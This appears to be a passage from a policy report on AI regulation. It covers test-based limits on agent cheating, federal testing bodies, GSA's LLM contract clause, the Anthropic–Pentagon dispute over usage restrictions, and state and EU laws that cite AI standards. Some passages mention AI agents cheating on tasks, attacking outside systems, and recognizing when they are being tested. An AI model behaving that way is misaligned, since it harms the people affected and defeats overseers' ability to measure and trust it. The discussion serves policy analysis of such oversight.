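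Targets suit frequent, minor faults better than rare disasters. A simple rate counts deleting one file and hacking an outside company as one cheat each. The regulator could set a much lower limit for serious acts, but checking it by counting would be impractical. To be 95 percent confident that an agent attacks outside systems in fewer than one in a million runs, an inspector would need about three million runs without an attack. For such dangers, it makes more sense to require strong containment and inspect the containment itself.

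Keeping test tasks private makes it hard for developers to train on them. Gray Swan keeps its tasks secret for this reason, and a regulator could do the same and also replace its own tasks on a schedule. But developers would object to a legal duty if they couldn't check in advance whether they met it, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the tasks were fair. Driving tests offer a reasonable compromise, since the authority publishes the skills and the passing standard but not the exact route. An AI regulator could likewise publish its definition of cheating, its scoring method and some old tasks. It would also have to show that each new set of tasks was about as difficult as the last. Otherwise, an unchanged model might pass in December and fail in June. Even when the tasks are secret, a model can still recognize a test, because an unfamiliar task can look artificial.

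A legislature could also name a testing body instead of a test. The law might require developers to have CAISI evaluate each frontier model and to meet the criteria CAISI had in force at the time. This is the best way to deal with tests that stop being informative, since the body could replace them as soon as that happened. The constitutional objection to private lawmaking would arise only if the law named a private tester, such as Gray Swan, without giving a federal agency the final say.

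NIST does not regulate anyone, so Congress would have to give CAISI new powers or have another agency turn CAISI's criteria into binding rules, much as GSA and other agencies do with the Access Board's guidelines. Some common ground for such criteria already exists, since an international group of government testing bodies has published practices its members agree on and a list of open questions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

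The law could end up only as strict as the testing body. CAISI has had three names since 2024, and in May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium and broadened the group's focus to include AI adoption. A future administration could relax the criteria without a vote in Congress. Lawmakers could limit this risk by writing a minimum into the statute and requiring the body to publish its reasons before loosening a test. The body could still tighten a test quickly.

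## AI requirements in federal contracts

Federal agencies can set conditions for the AI models they buy without waiting for Congress to pass a safety law. In 2026 GSA wrote a standard clause for contracts involving large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The clause lets the government test a model and stop using it at any time, but published accounts of the clause don't mention a minimum safety level for models. The same year, the Defense Department pressed the AI developer Anthropic to drop two restrictions on how the military could use its models.

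### From White House memoranda to a contract clause

In a March 2024 memorandum, the White House budget office under President Joe Biden told agencies to follow minimum practices when they used AI that could affect people's rights or safety. For example, an agency had to assess the AI's likely effects and test it under realistic conditions. A second memorandum later that year covered buying AI. In April 2025, President Donald Trump's administration replaced both with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. The administration kept minimum practices for "high-impact" uses and encouraged agencies to buy American AI.

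The memoranda direct agencies, not suppliers. But an agency that has to assess a chatbot's effects needs information that only the supplier has, and the supplier can refuse to provide it unless the contract requires it. Agencies also needed contract terms to carry out Trump's July 2025 order to buy only LLMs that followed "unbiased AI principles", which required models to be truthful and politically neutral.

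GSA put such terms into clause 552.239-7001. GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, so one clause can apply to suppliers across the government. It issued the clause as a class deviation, which changes the wording of a class of contracts before the agency has amended its regulations. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, explains that a deviation stays in effect until GSA rescinds it or adds it to the regulations. GSA's contracting officers could use the AI clause from its release in late September 2026 and had to use it from October 19. They can also add it to an existing contract if they give the supplier something in return.

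GSA plans a formal rulemaking with public comment but has given no dates. Until the rulemaking is finished, the clause is policy, and GSA could withdraw it more easily than the 1969 regulation in which the agency made A117.1-1961 mandatory.

### Which purchases the clause covers

The clause applies when the government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots, agents and document tools with built-in LLMs as examples. The clause does not apply if the supplier uses the LLM only in its internal systems, or if the government doesn't need or use the product's LLM features.

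The clause covers a chatbot that a benefits agency buys to answer questions from the public, but generally not one that the staff of an accounting firm hired by the agency use to draft their own emails. Nor would it cover a system that uses a different kind of AI to identify vehicles in satellite images, however dangerous its mistakes might be.

### What suppliers must do

Many of the duties concern data. The government owns what its staff type into the model and what the model produces. GSA's June draft expressly prohibited suppliers from using this data to train or improve an LLM, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The final clause also protects records that reveal how the government works. For example, someone who saw in a log that analysts had suddenly asked hundreds of questions about one country could infer what they were working on, even if no single question was secret.

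When the contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete the government's data and any version of the model it customized for the government, and document the deletion.

Other duties concern the model's behavior and changes to it.

| Subject | Duty or right | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | The contractor reports a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | The government depends on the contractor to report itself |
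| Weaker safeguards | The contractor reports a material change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers less accurate within seven days | The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change |
| Replacement models | Before retiring a model, the contractor offers access to its successor for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | The contractor only has to make reasonable efforts |
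| Records of an agent's work | The contractor supplies a summary of the steps an agent took and the sources it used | The duty covers only the steps that the system records |
| Testing | The government can run its own automated tests on the system its staff use | The contractor only has to make best efforts to supply the tools |
| Suspension | The government can stop using the model at any time | Other customers can keep using it |

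The seven-day notice offers limited protection because the seven days start only when the supplier discovers a change. Suppose the supplier of the benefits chatbot updates it on March 1 and accidentally weakens a filter that blocks dangerous medical advice. If its engineers notice on March 20, the supplier has until March 27 to tell the agency. The public could have used the weakened chatbot for 26 days without the supplier breaking this rule. A supplier that tests its updates poorly may never discover the change or have to report it.

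The right to test is more useful because it doesn't depend on the supplier's own claims. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the government can test the product as its staff use it, rather than a demonstration version. Many agencies rarely tested the software they bought under Section 508, even though suppliers' conformance reports were unreliable. The AI clause makes testing easier but doesn't require it.

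Testing a replacement model properly could also take up much of the time allowed. Checking a 1 percent limit on cheating, without failing too many models that meet it, would take around 14,000 runs. An agency would have to complete about 467 runs a day to finish in 30 days, or 933 a day to finish in 15. That is feasible for short automated tasks but could be expensive for an AI agent that works for hours on each task.

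The supplier may not control the schedule either, because a company that sells a chatbot built on another developer's model can lose access when that developer retires the model. Zava explains that the company must then pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to give the agency access to the replacement.

### What passes to subcontractors

A contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data. The contractor must use best efforts to vet them, and can use the subcontractors' own attestations and a record of its checks to show compliance. The government therefore relies on self-attestation by companies it has no contract with.

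The June draft based these duties on a company's role, such as developer or operator. GSA now bases them on whether the subcontractor handles government data, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The chipmaker Nvidia had argued for this, writing that obligations should "follow the data".

This test makes sense for privacy, because a company that never receives the data cannot leak it, but it works less well for safety. If a contractor downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers, the developer never sees any government data, so it has no duties under the clause. But the developer chose the training methods that largely determine whether the model follows harmful instructions or cheats on a task. The contractor can test the model and add filters, but may not be able to fix those faults.

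### Whether the clause cites a safety standard

GSA could have written an outside standard into the clause, much as the Defense Department did with NIST's cybersecurity requirements. Wiley, Will and Zava describe the final clause in some detail, and none mentions a safety standard that a model has to meet. Wiley's summary mentions a NIST security document, but GSA cites it only to define open-source software.

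GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came closer. It would have required suppliers to provide, on request, documentation consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The government would have learned how a supplier managed risk, but not whether its model was safe.

The final clause gives the government wide discretion instead. The government can test for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and it can stop using the model whatever the results. An equivalent lease would let GSA inspect the ramp and end the lease if dissatisfied, but wouldn't set a maximum slope. The landlord would want to please GSA but wouldn't know how steep the ramp could be.

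This lets an agency replace a test that is no longer useful without amending the clause, and keep its tests secret. GSA's March draft stated that the government had no obligation to disclose its benchmarks.

But suppliers would find it hard to know in advance whether they complied. ACT (2026), a technology trade group, asked GSA to give suppliers, when they signed a contract, a fixed, general description of the benchmarks for political neutrality. It also wanted contractors to be able to assess risks with NIST's framework. The request for a description is reasonable, since a general description would not reveal the test questions.

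Discretion also makes the government's performance harder to judge. GAO could fail federal buildings in 1974 because A117.1-1961 gave it a checklist. Without a similar checklist, an auditor of AI contracts could find out whether an agency had tested a model, but not whether the agency was right to accept the results.

### How the clause changed between March and October

GSA published two drafts for comment before the final text. The first came out in March 2026. The second came out in June, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by August 3.

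| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | AI capabilities sold through GSA's main catalog of contracts | Any GSA contract in which an LLM processes government data, except common products such as word processors | Products in which an LLM is a material feature, including document and productivity tools |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Allowed after a risk assessment | Rules on origin and foreign control, which contractors need not pass on to makers of fully open models |
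| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Still based on the unbiased AI principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
| Other companies' AI | The contractor answers for every provider it uses | Different duties for four kinds of company | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

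The March draft also had two terms that could have weakened safeguards. One gave the government a license to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose", and the other prohibited the AI from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Suppose a developer's policy was to block all requests for working computer viruses, and a government security team asked for one to test its own network. The request might be lawful, so the developer could have had to turn off its filter for the team. GSA did not require suppliers to retrain their models, so a model trained to refuse such requests might still have refused.

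In June GSA replaced the license for any lawful purpose with a narrower one, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. GSA also gave contractors more protection by stating that they kept ownership of the underlying model and any reference material they had supplied.

The final clause also reduced one of the financial risks for contractors. If the government ends an order because the contractor broke the rules, the contractor may have to pay for shutting the system down, but no more than 25 percent of the order's value.

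### What companies and civil liberties groups objected to

Companies objected most to being responsible for things they couldn't control. Palantir, which sells software that can run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold the company responsible for everything a third party's AI did. It urged GSA to withdraw the proposal and argued that the agency had no authority to write a government-wide rule. GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

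Nvidia had almost the opposite complaint. The June draft required contractors to pass duties on to the developers of open models, who publish their models for anyone to download and may have no dealings with the government. Those developers could not have complied, so agencies would in effect have lost access to their models. Nvidia and Palantir were both right that the draft gave duties to companies that couldn't carry them out. But if neither the developer nor the company running the model is responsible for its behavior, the agency bears the risk.

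Contractors also worried about the clause's scope. In April the Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents them, asked GSA to exclude products in which AI played a minor part. In August it complained that GSA hadn't explained when an LLM "processed" government data. GSA largely met the first request by limiting the clause to products with an LLM as a material feature, though the word "material" will probably cause arguments too.

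Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected mainly to the unbiased AI principles. They feared that officials could use a vague demand for neutrality to punish suppliers whose models gave answers the officials disliked. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, found the groups relieved but still cautious about the final text. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it left less room for political pressure. Suppliers must still provide documents about the principles on request, and the government can test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, said she didn't know exactly what that meant.

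An exact standard would help with this problem too. If GSA published a definition of bias and a passing score, a supplier could show that its model met the standard, and officials would find it harder to reject the model for political reasons. GSA would then have to defend its definition in public, which may be difficult when people disagree about what counts as neutral.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

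Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion, gives the main dates.

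In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

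The department argued that it was asking only for lawful uses. It denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that worked without human involvement, and did not want a private company to decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. There is a good case for the department's position. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no such power over Anthropic, and commanders need to know that a system will not refuse a request during an operation.

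Amodei replied that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The company had good reason to doubt that the law alone was enough of a limit. Congress wrote most surveillance law before AI could easily search and combine millions of people's records, so a use can be lawful because nobody foresaw it. If the department had no interest in either use, the two prohibitions would hardly have restricted it, although it could still object to them on principle.

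Anthropic challenged the decision in court. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled against it 2–1, with Judge Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk covered by a 2018 law on the government's supply chain. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was weighing its options after the ruling.

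The court decided whether the department could exclude Claude, not whether Anthropic's restrictions were wise. But the ruling strengthens the government in negotiations with other developers. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere, but the department also kept its contractors from using Claude in department systems. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor might do so to avoid separating its military work from the rest of its business.

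GSA's March draft made a similar demand, for a license covering any lawful purpose. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft appeared shortly after the Defense Department's ultimatum. GSA then narrowed the license while the Defense Department kept its demand, so the two ended up asking suppliers for different rights.

Some AI safeguards restrict the buyer because they work by preventing certain uses, and a government that wants those uses may see the safeguard as a defect. Accessibility rules never led to quite this conflict. A landlord who built a gentler ramp than A117.1 required spent more money but did not restrict what GSA could do in the building.

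### How much leverage federal buyers have

A federal contract gives the government influence over an AI developer only if the developer would rather accept the contract's terms than lose the business. The revenue at stake has been small. In June 2025, the Defense Department awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million over about a year, but committed only about $2 million at the start. The full $200 million would have been about 2 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was then around $10 billion. OpenAI's revenue has since grown several times over, so an agreement of the same size would now be a much smaller share.

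Civilian agencies paid far less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer their products to federal agencies for a year at $1 per agency, and Google offered its own at 47 cents per agency. No developer would delay a model's release or redesign its training to keep so little income.

Total federal spending on AI is larger but hard to measure, since agencies often buy AI as part of bigger software contracts. The Brookings Institution's *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (2024) found that by August 2023 agencies had committed about $675 million under contracts it identified as AI-related, and that those contracts could eventually be worth up to about $4.6 billion. Most of that potential value was in defense. The figures covered all kinds of AI, so the leading model developers would have received only part of the money.

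Revenue understates the government's influence in some ways. Companies probably offered such low prices because they expected agencies to pay more once staff depended on the products. A federal contract can also reassure banks and hospitals that a product is secure. And a large contractor that can't use a model in its government work may choose not to use it elsewhere either.

But Anthropic's refusal shows how limited that influence can be. In July 2025 the Defense Department had given it an agreement with a $200 million ceiling, the same as OpenAI's, yet the company was willing to lose the department's business rather than remove two restrictions. A developer could also refuse a safety requirement it considered too costly. GSA's clause is also easier to avoid than a law, and some companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts.

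The federal government has less leverage over the leading AI developers than it had over builders. An architect who wanted to design a federal office building had to deal with the government, and GSA could make the whole fee conditional on an accessible entrance. The leading AI developers earn most of their money from other customers. They can accept conditions that add a little paperwork or require a separate configuration for government users, but they are less likely to accept a condition that changes how they train a model for everyone. The government could therefore get safer models for its own staff without making other people's models any safer.

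### Georgetown's proposal for minimum standards

*Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed a more demanding use of federal contracts. The government would enforce AI risk management through procurement rules, as it already did for cybersecurity. The White House had just set minimum practices for agencies' own use of AI, and contracts could extend such practices to suppliers.

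A minimum standard for the benefits chatbot might require its supplier to have the model independently tested before delivery, fix serious faults and repeat the test after every major update. An agency could refuse to pay if the supplier skipped a step. Suppliers would also have reason to prepare before bidding, since a company without test results couldn't win the contract.

GSA's experience supports part of the proposal. GSA went from a first draft to a mandatory clause in about seven months, without a new law, and persuaded at least some critics. HUD, by contrast, took more than a decade to recognize one edition of A117.1. GSA has also secured the right to test the product in use, which a minimum standard would need. It could add a reference to a standard when it turns the clause into a regulation.

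Cybersecurity is a less encouraging precedent than it was in 2024. Many defense contractors did not meet even a detailed standard, and the department has since suspended its plan to require more outside assessments under CMMC. An AI standard that relied on suppliers' own claims could fail in the same way, and one that relied on outside testers would need enough of them to be available before the rule took effect.

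GSA would also have to find a standard to cite. NIST's framework would be easy to cite, but a supplier can follow it without showing that its model is safe. For now, the proposal would work better for a few narrow duties, such as protecting the files that contain a model, reporting serious incidents and giving outside testers access. An inspector could check each of these without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

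The dispute with Anthropic raises a problem for CSET's proposal, which by itself works only if the government wants the standard. An administration that can add a safety requirement to its contracts can also remove it, or demand that suppliers loosen their own. Congress could limit this by writing the minimum into a statute and barring agencies from penalizing suppliers that exceed it. It did something similar for buildings in 1976, when it required agencies to set accessibility standards that they had previously only been allowed to set. Congress would still have to decide whether a supplier's limits on military use counted as exceeding the minimum, and the Defense Department would probably oppose any law that counted them.

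## AI standards named in state and European law

Several American states and the European Union have passed laws that refer to outside AI standards. Unlike contract clauses, these laws can apply to companies that sell nothing to the government. But most of the American references require little, and Colorado repealed the strictest one in May 2026, before it took effect.

Legislators can refer to an outside standard in five ways. Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications, and a law refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Under a safe harbor, following the framework protects the bank from liability. An affirmative defense also protects the bank, but the bank has to prove its compliance after the state accuses it of a violation. Under a duty to consider, the bank must take the framework into account when it writes its own rules, but may depart from it. A duty to disclose only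 requires the bank to publish whether and how it uses such standards. Under a presumption of compliance, regulators assume that a bank following the standard has obeyed the law unless someone else shows that it hasn't.

| Law | Technique | Document and edition | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (2025) | Defense | "Most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or another recognized framework | Attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
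| Colorado (2024) | Duty to consider, and a defense | "Latest version" of NIST's framework; ISO/IEC 42001, with no year | Attorney general | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado (2026) | None | None | Attorney general | Due to start in January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Duty to disclose | Standards in general | Attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Duty to disclose | Standards in general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | Due to start in January 2027 |
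| EU AI Act (2024) | Presumption | European standards that the European Commission has accepted | National authorities, and the Commission for general-purpose models | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

### The Texas defense

Texas bans a short list of deliberate acts, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or encourage suicide. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a company "may not be found liable" if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One way is through an internal review process, if the company also "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile. The profile applies NIST's general framework to AI that produces text, images and similar content.

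The text of this clause better supports a narrow reading, in which following the profile protects a company only if its own review process also found the violation. The legislature listed the profile as a condition on one way of discovering a violation. Lawyers have read the clause more generously. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a law firm's summary, lists compliance with the profile as a defense in itself, as does Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey of state laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Suppose a manager at a tenant-screening company sets its AI to reject applicants of one religion. On the generous reading, the company escapes liability if it generally followed the profile, even if its own review process didn't find the violation.

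Companies also have less reason to follow the NIST framework than the law's reference to it suggests. If the screening company had found the problem through testing or a customer's complaint, it could use the defense without following any framework. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. A company that fixes it, documents the repair and changes its policies cannot be sued, so many companies may never need the defense. Those that need it face penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that could have been fixed, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that could not. People harmed by the AI cannot sue under the law.

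The Texas law cites the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, which makes the reference dynamic. NIST is a public body and the profile is optional, so this is less of a constitutional problem than letting a private committee rewrite a binding rule. But a federal agency can now change what counts as a defense in Texas without a vote by the state's legislators. Companies can also choose another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework, and the law doesn't specify who decides which frameworks qualify.

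### Colorado's repealed act

Colorado went further in 2024 with an act that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The text that the Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed required most companies using such AI to have a risk management program that was "reasonable considering" NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Companies could also take account of their size and the kind of AI they used, so a bank could skip a step in NIST's framework if it had a good reason.

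The act's affirmative defense was harder to use than the one in Texas. The company had to discover and cure the violation, and also comply with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. It had to prove all this to the attorney general, who could designate other acceptable frameworks. Like Texas, Colorado did not allow private suits.

The Colorado AI Act's requirements never applied. The state delayed the act from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The AI company xAI challenged it in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case. The court suspended enforcement in April, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14.

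The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention NIST or ISO. It requires companies to tell people when an automated system will materially influence a decision about a job, loan, home or similar opportunity. After an unfavorable decision, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. It must also let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human to reconsider. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

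Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* welcomed the removal of "vague standards". The new duties are easier to check. An investigator can compare two dates to see whether the bank sent its explanation within 30 days, but under the old law would have struggled to decide whether the bank's program was "reasonable considering" a framework without minimum requirements. But the new law regulates what the bank tells an applicant and leaves discrimination itself to older laws. Colorado also expects little enforcement. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work would need less than half of one full-time employee.

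A duty to consider outside standards survives in Montana, where Fryc reports that it covers AI in critical infrastructure.

### Published frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already doing so voluntarily.

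The California framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. The legislature named no document or edition. A developer might satisfy the duty either by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 in full or by explaining that it uses only parts of NIST's advice. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the published version, so outsiders may not be able to see how a developer applied a standard.

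The duty still has some force because SB 53 lets the state penalize a developer that breaks its own framework. If a developer promises to test every model against a particular standard and then skips the test, the attorney general can sue. The promise makes the standard enforceable against that developer, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to break.

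Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the law closer to California's and addressed her complaint by having each company supply the details. Large developers must implement, publish and adhere to their own frameworks, according to Davis Polk, and must disclose how they "handle" outside standards, according to Fryc.

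The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million. California's cap is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act. If that power extends to the contents of the frameworks, the department could make the act's references more exact by specifying which standards and editions developers must address, much as HUD supplied the edition years that Congress had left out of the fair housing law.

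### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

The European Union gives private standards a larger role. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets general requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for hiring, grading exams and deciding who gets credit. For example, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and secure, and a person must be able to oversee it. The Act gives no figure for accuracy and leaves such details to harmonised standards, which private European bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

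After the committee agrees on a standard, the Commission decides whether to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If it does, regulators presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can ignore the standard, but must then show another way that its system meets those requirements. A new edition gets the same status only when the Commission publishes a new reference, so the committee cannot change the law by itself.

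Following a standard can also spare a company an outside inspection. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, may assess their own systems. A provider of a system that identifies people by their faces may do so only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, an independent body must inspect the system.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish writing standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which was always ambitious. Choi reports that in its early work on computing standards, NIST took an average of three years to write a standard alone and five years to write one with an outside industry group. The European committee had less than two years, and the Act was not final for the first of them. The committee couldn't just adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard helps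 an organization manage its own risks, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people. It also had to reach consensus among national delegations.

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but companies would have had no standards specifying what was enough to meet the general requirements. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, citing the missing standards as one reason. The resulting amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

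Under the ADA, by contrast, builders kept using the 1991 measurements while the Justice Department was slow to issue new ones. Europe had no older AI standard to use in the meantime. Following a harmonised standard was supposed to be optional, but the lack of one helped to delay the law for everyone, including companies that could have complied without it. The AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when the private bodies fail to produce standards. Like harmonised standards, these create a presumption of conformity, and they could prevent a second delay if the Commission starts early enough.

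No state law in the table creates a presumption like Europe's, but legislators have proposed one. Fryc describes a Washington State bill, HB 2157, under which a company following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would be presumed to comply.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. No harmonised standard for these duties existed when they began in August 2025, but the Act provides for a code of practice as a temporary substitute. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

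Until a harmonised standard is available, developers can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, which the Act gives only to developers that follow the standard. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

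That chapter applies to the most capable models. It sets out more specific steps than California's law does, including outside evaluation of a model before release, with some exceptions. But the developer defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. The Commission could more easily show that a company skipped an evaluation than that it accepted too much risk. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than the states can.

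### Whether a company can know what is enough

The 1988 fair housing clause worked as a safe harbor partly because A117.1 contains measurements that a judge could check. A Texas court would have a much harder job with NIST's Generative AI Profile, which suggests more than 200 actions and requires none. If the tenant-screening company took 150 of them, nobody could tell from the profile alone whether it had "substantially" complied, or whether the ones it left out were the important ones. Choi cites the legal scholar Charlotte Tschider, who found that flexible cybersecurity frameworks create "great difficulty" for courts trying to judge whether a company's security was reasonable.

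An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would give a court firmer evidence, but only about how the company is managed. Europe's harmonised standards could come closest to the 1988 clause if they contain requirements an inspector can test. If they mainly describe procedures, regulators will presume a system is safe because its maker kept good records.

There is still a reasonable case for safe harbors, which encourage companies to manage risk without forcing the same method on a hospital, a bank and a small software firm. A company operating in all fifty states can build one program around a recognized framework, which Fryc considers more realistic than anticipating every state's law. Safe harbors also let a legislature act before anyone has agreed on exact limits.

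Fryc also argues that courts already use frameworks such as NIST's to decide whether a company took reasonable care, but the evidence is thin. The two decisions Fryc quotes on industry standards and negligence date from 2000 and 2012, before NIST's AI framework existed. They make it likely that courts will admit such frameworks as evidence, but they don't show that any court has done so.

The main objection to safe harbors is that they reward paperwork. The bank could appoint a risk officer, fill in every form and keep using a system that wrongly rejects good applicants. Ordinary liability law offers some protection against this, because courts generally treat compliance with an industry standard as evidence of care and can also consider what else the company knew. Fryc cites manufacturers that followed industry standards but still faced punitive damages, including one that knew of a remaining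 danger and failed to warn people. A safe harbor that makes compliance conclusive proof of care would remove that protection.

Legislators can write the protection more narrowly. Colorado's repealed defense sensibly required a company to fix the violation before using it. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from product liability suits only if they test their systems and send the state attorney general the results of adversarial testing. Investigators could then examine those results as well as a policy document. But the bills require testing "consistent with industry best practices", which again leaves unclear what testing is enough. A legislature could also deny protection to any company that knew of a serious risk and did nothing about it.

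### Federal bills and the effort to override state laws

Federal officials could get references to AI standards removed from state law before companies have much experience with them. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). "Standard" here means a national policy, and the order did not make any technical document binding on developers. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so agencies have to persuade a court to block the law, as the Justice Department tried to do in Colorado.

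Congress could directly override, or preempt, state laws. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

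The draft's wording would probably apply most directly to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both regulate the companies that develop frontier models. Texas's law covers both developing and deploying AI, so part of it might remain in force. Colorado's new law mostly concerns how companies use automated systems in decisions about people, so it would be harder to describe as targeting development.

The same draft could create a stronger reference to a standard than any it removed, because auditors need criteria and Congress could borrow them from a standards body. Congress could also write the criteria itself or leave them to an agency. If the audits only checked whether each developer had followed its own framework, they would add outside inspection to California's approach but would not set a common minimum for all developers.

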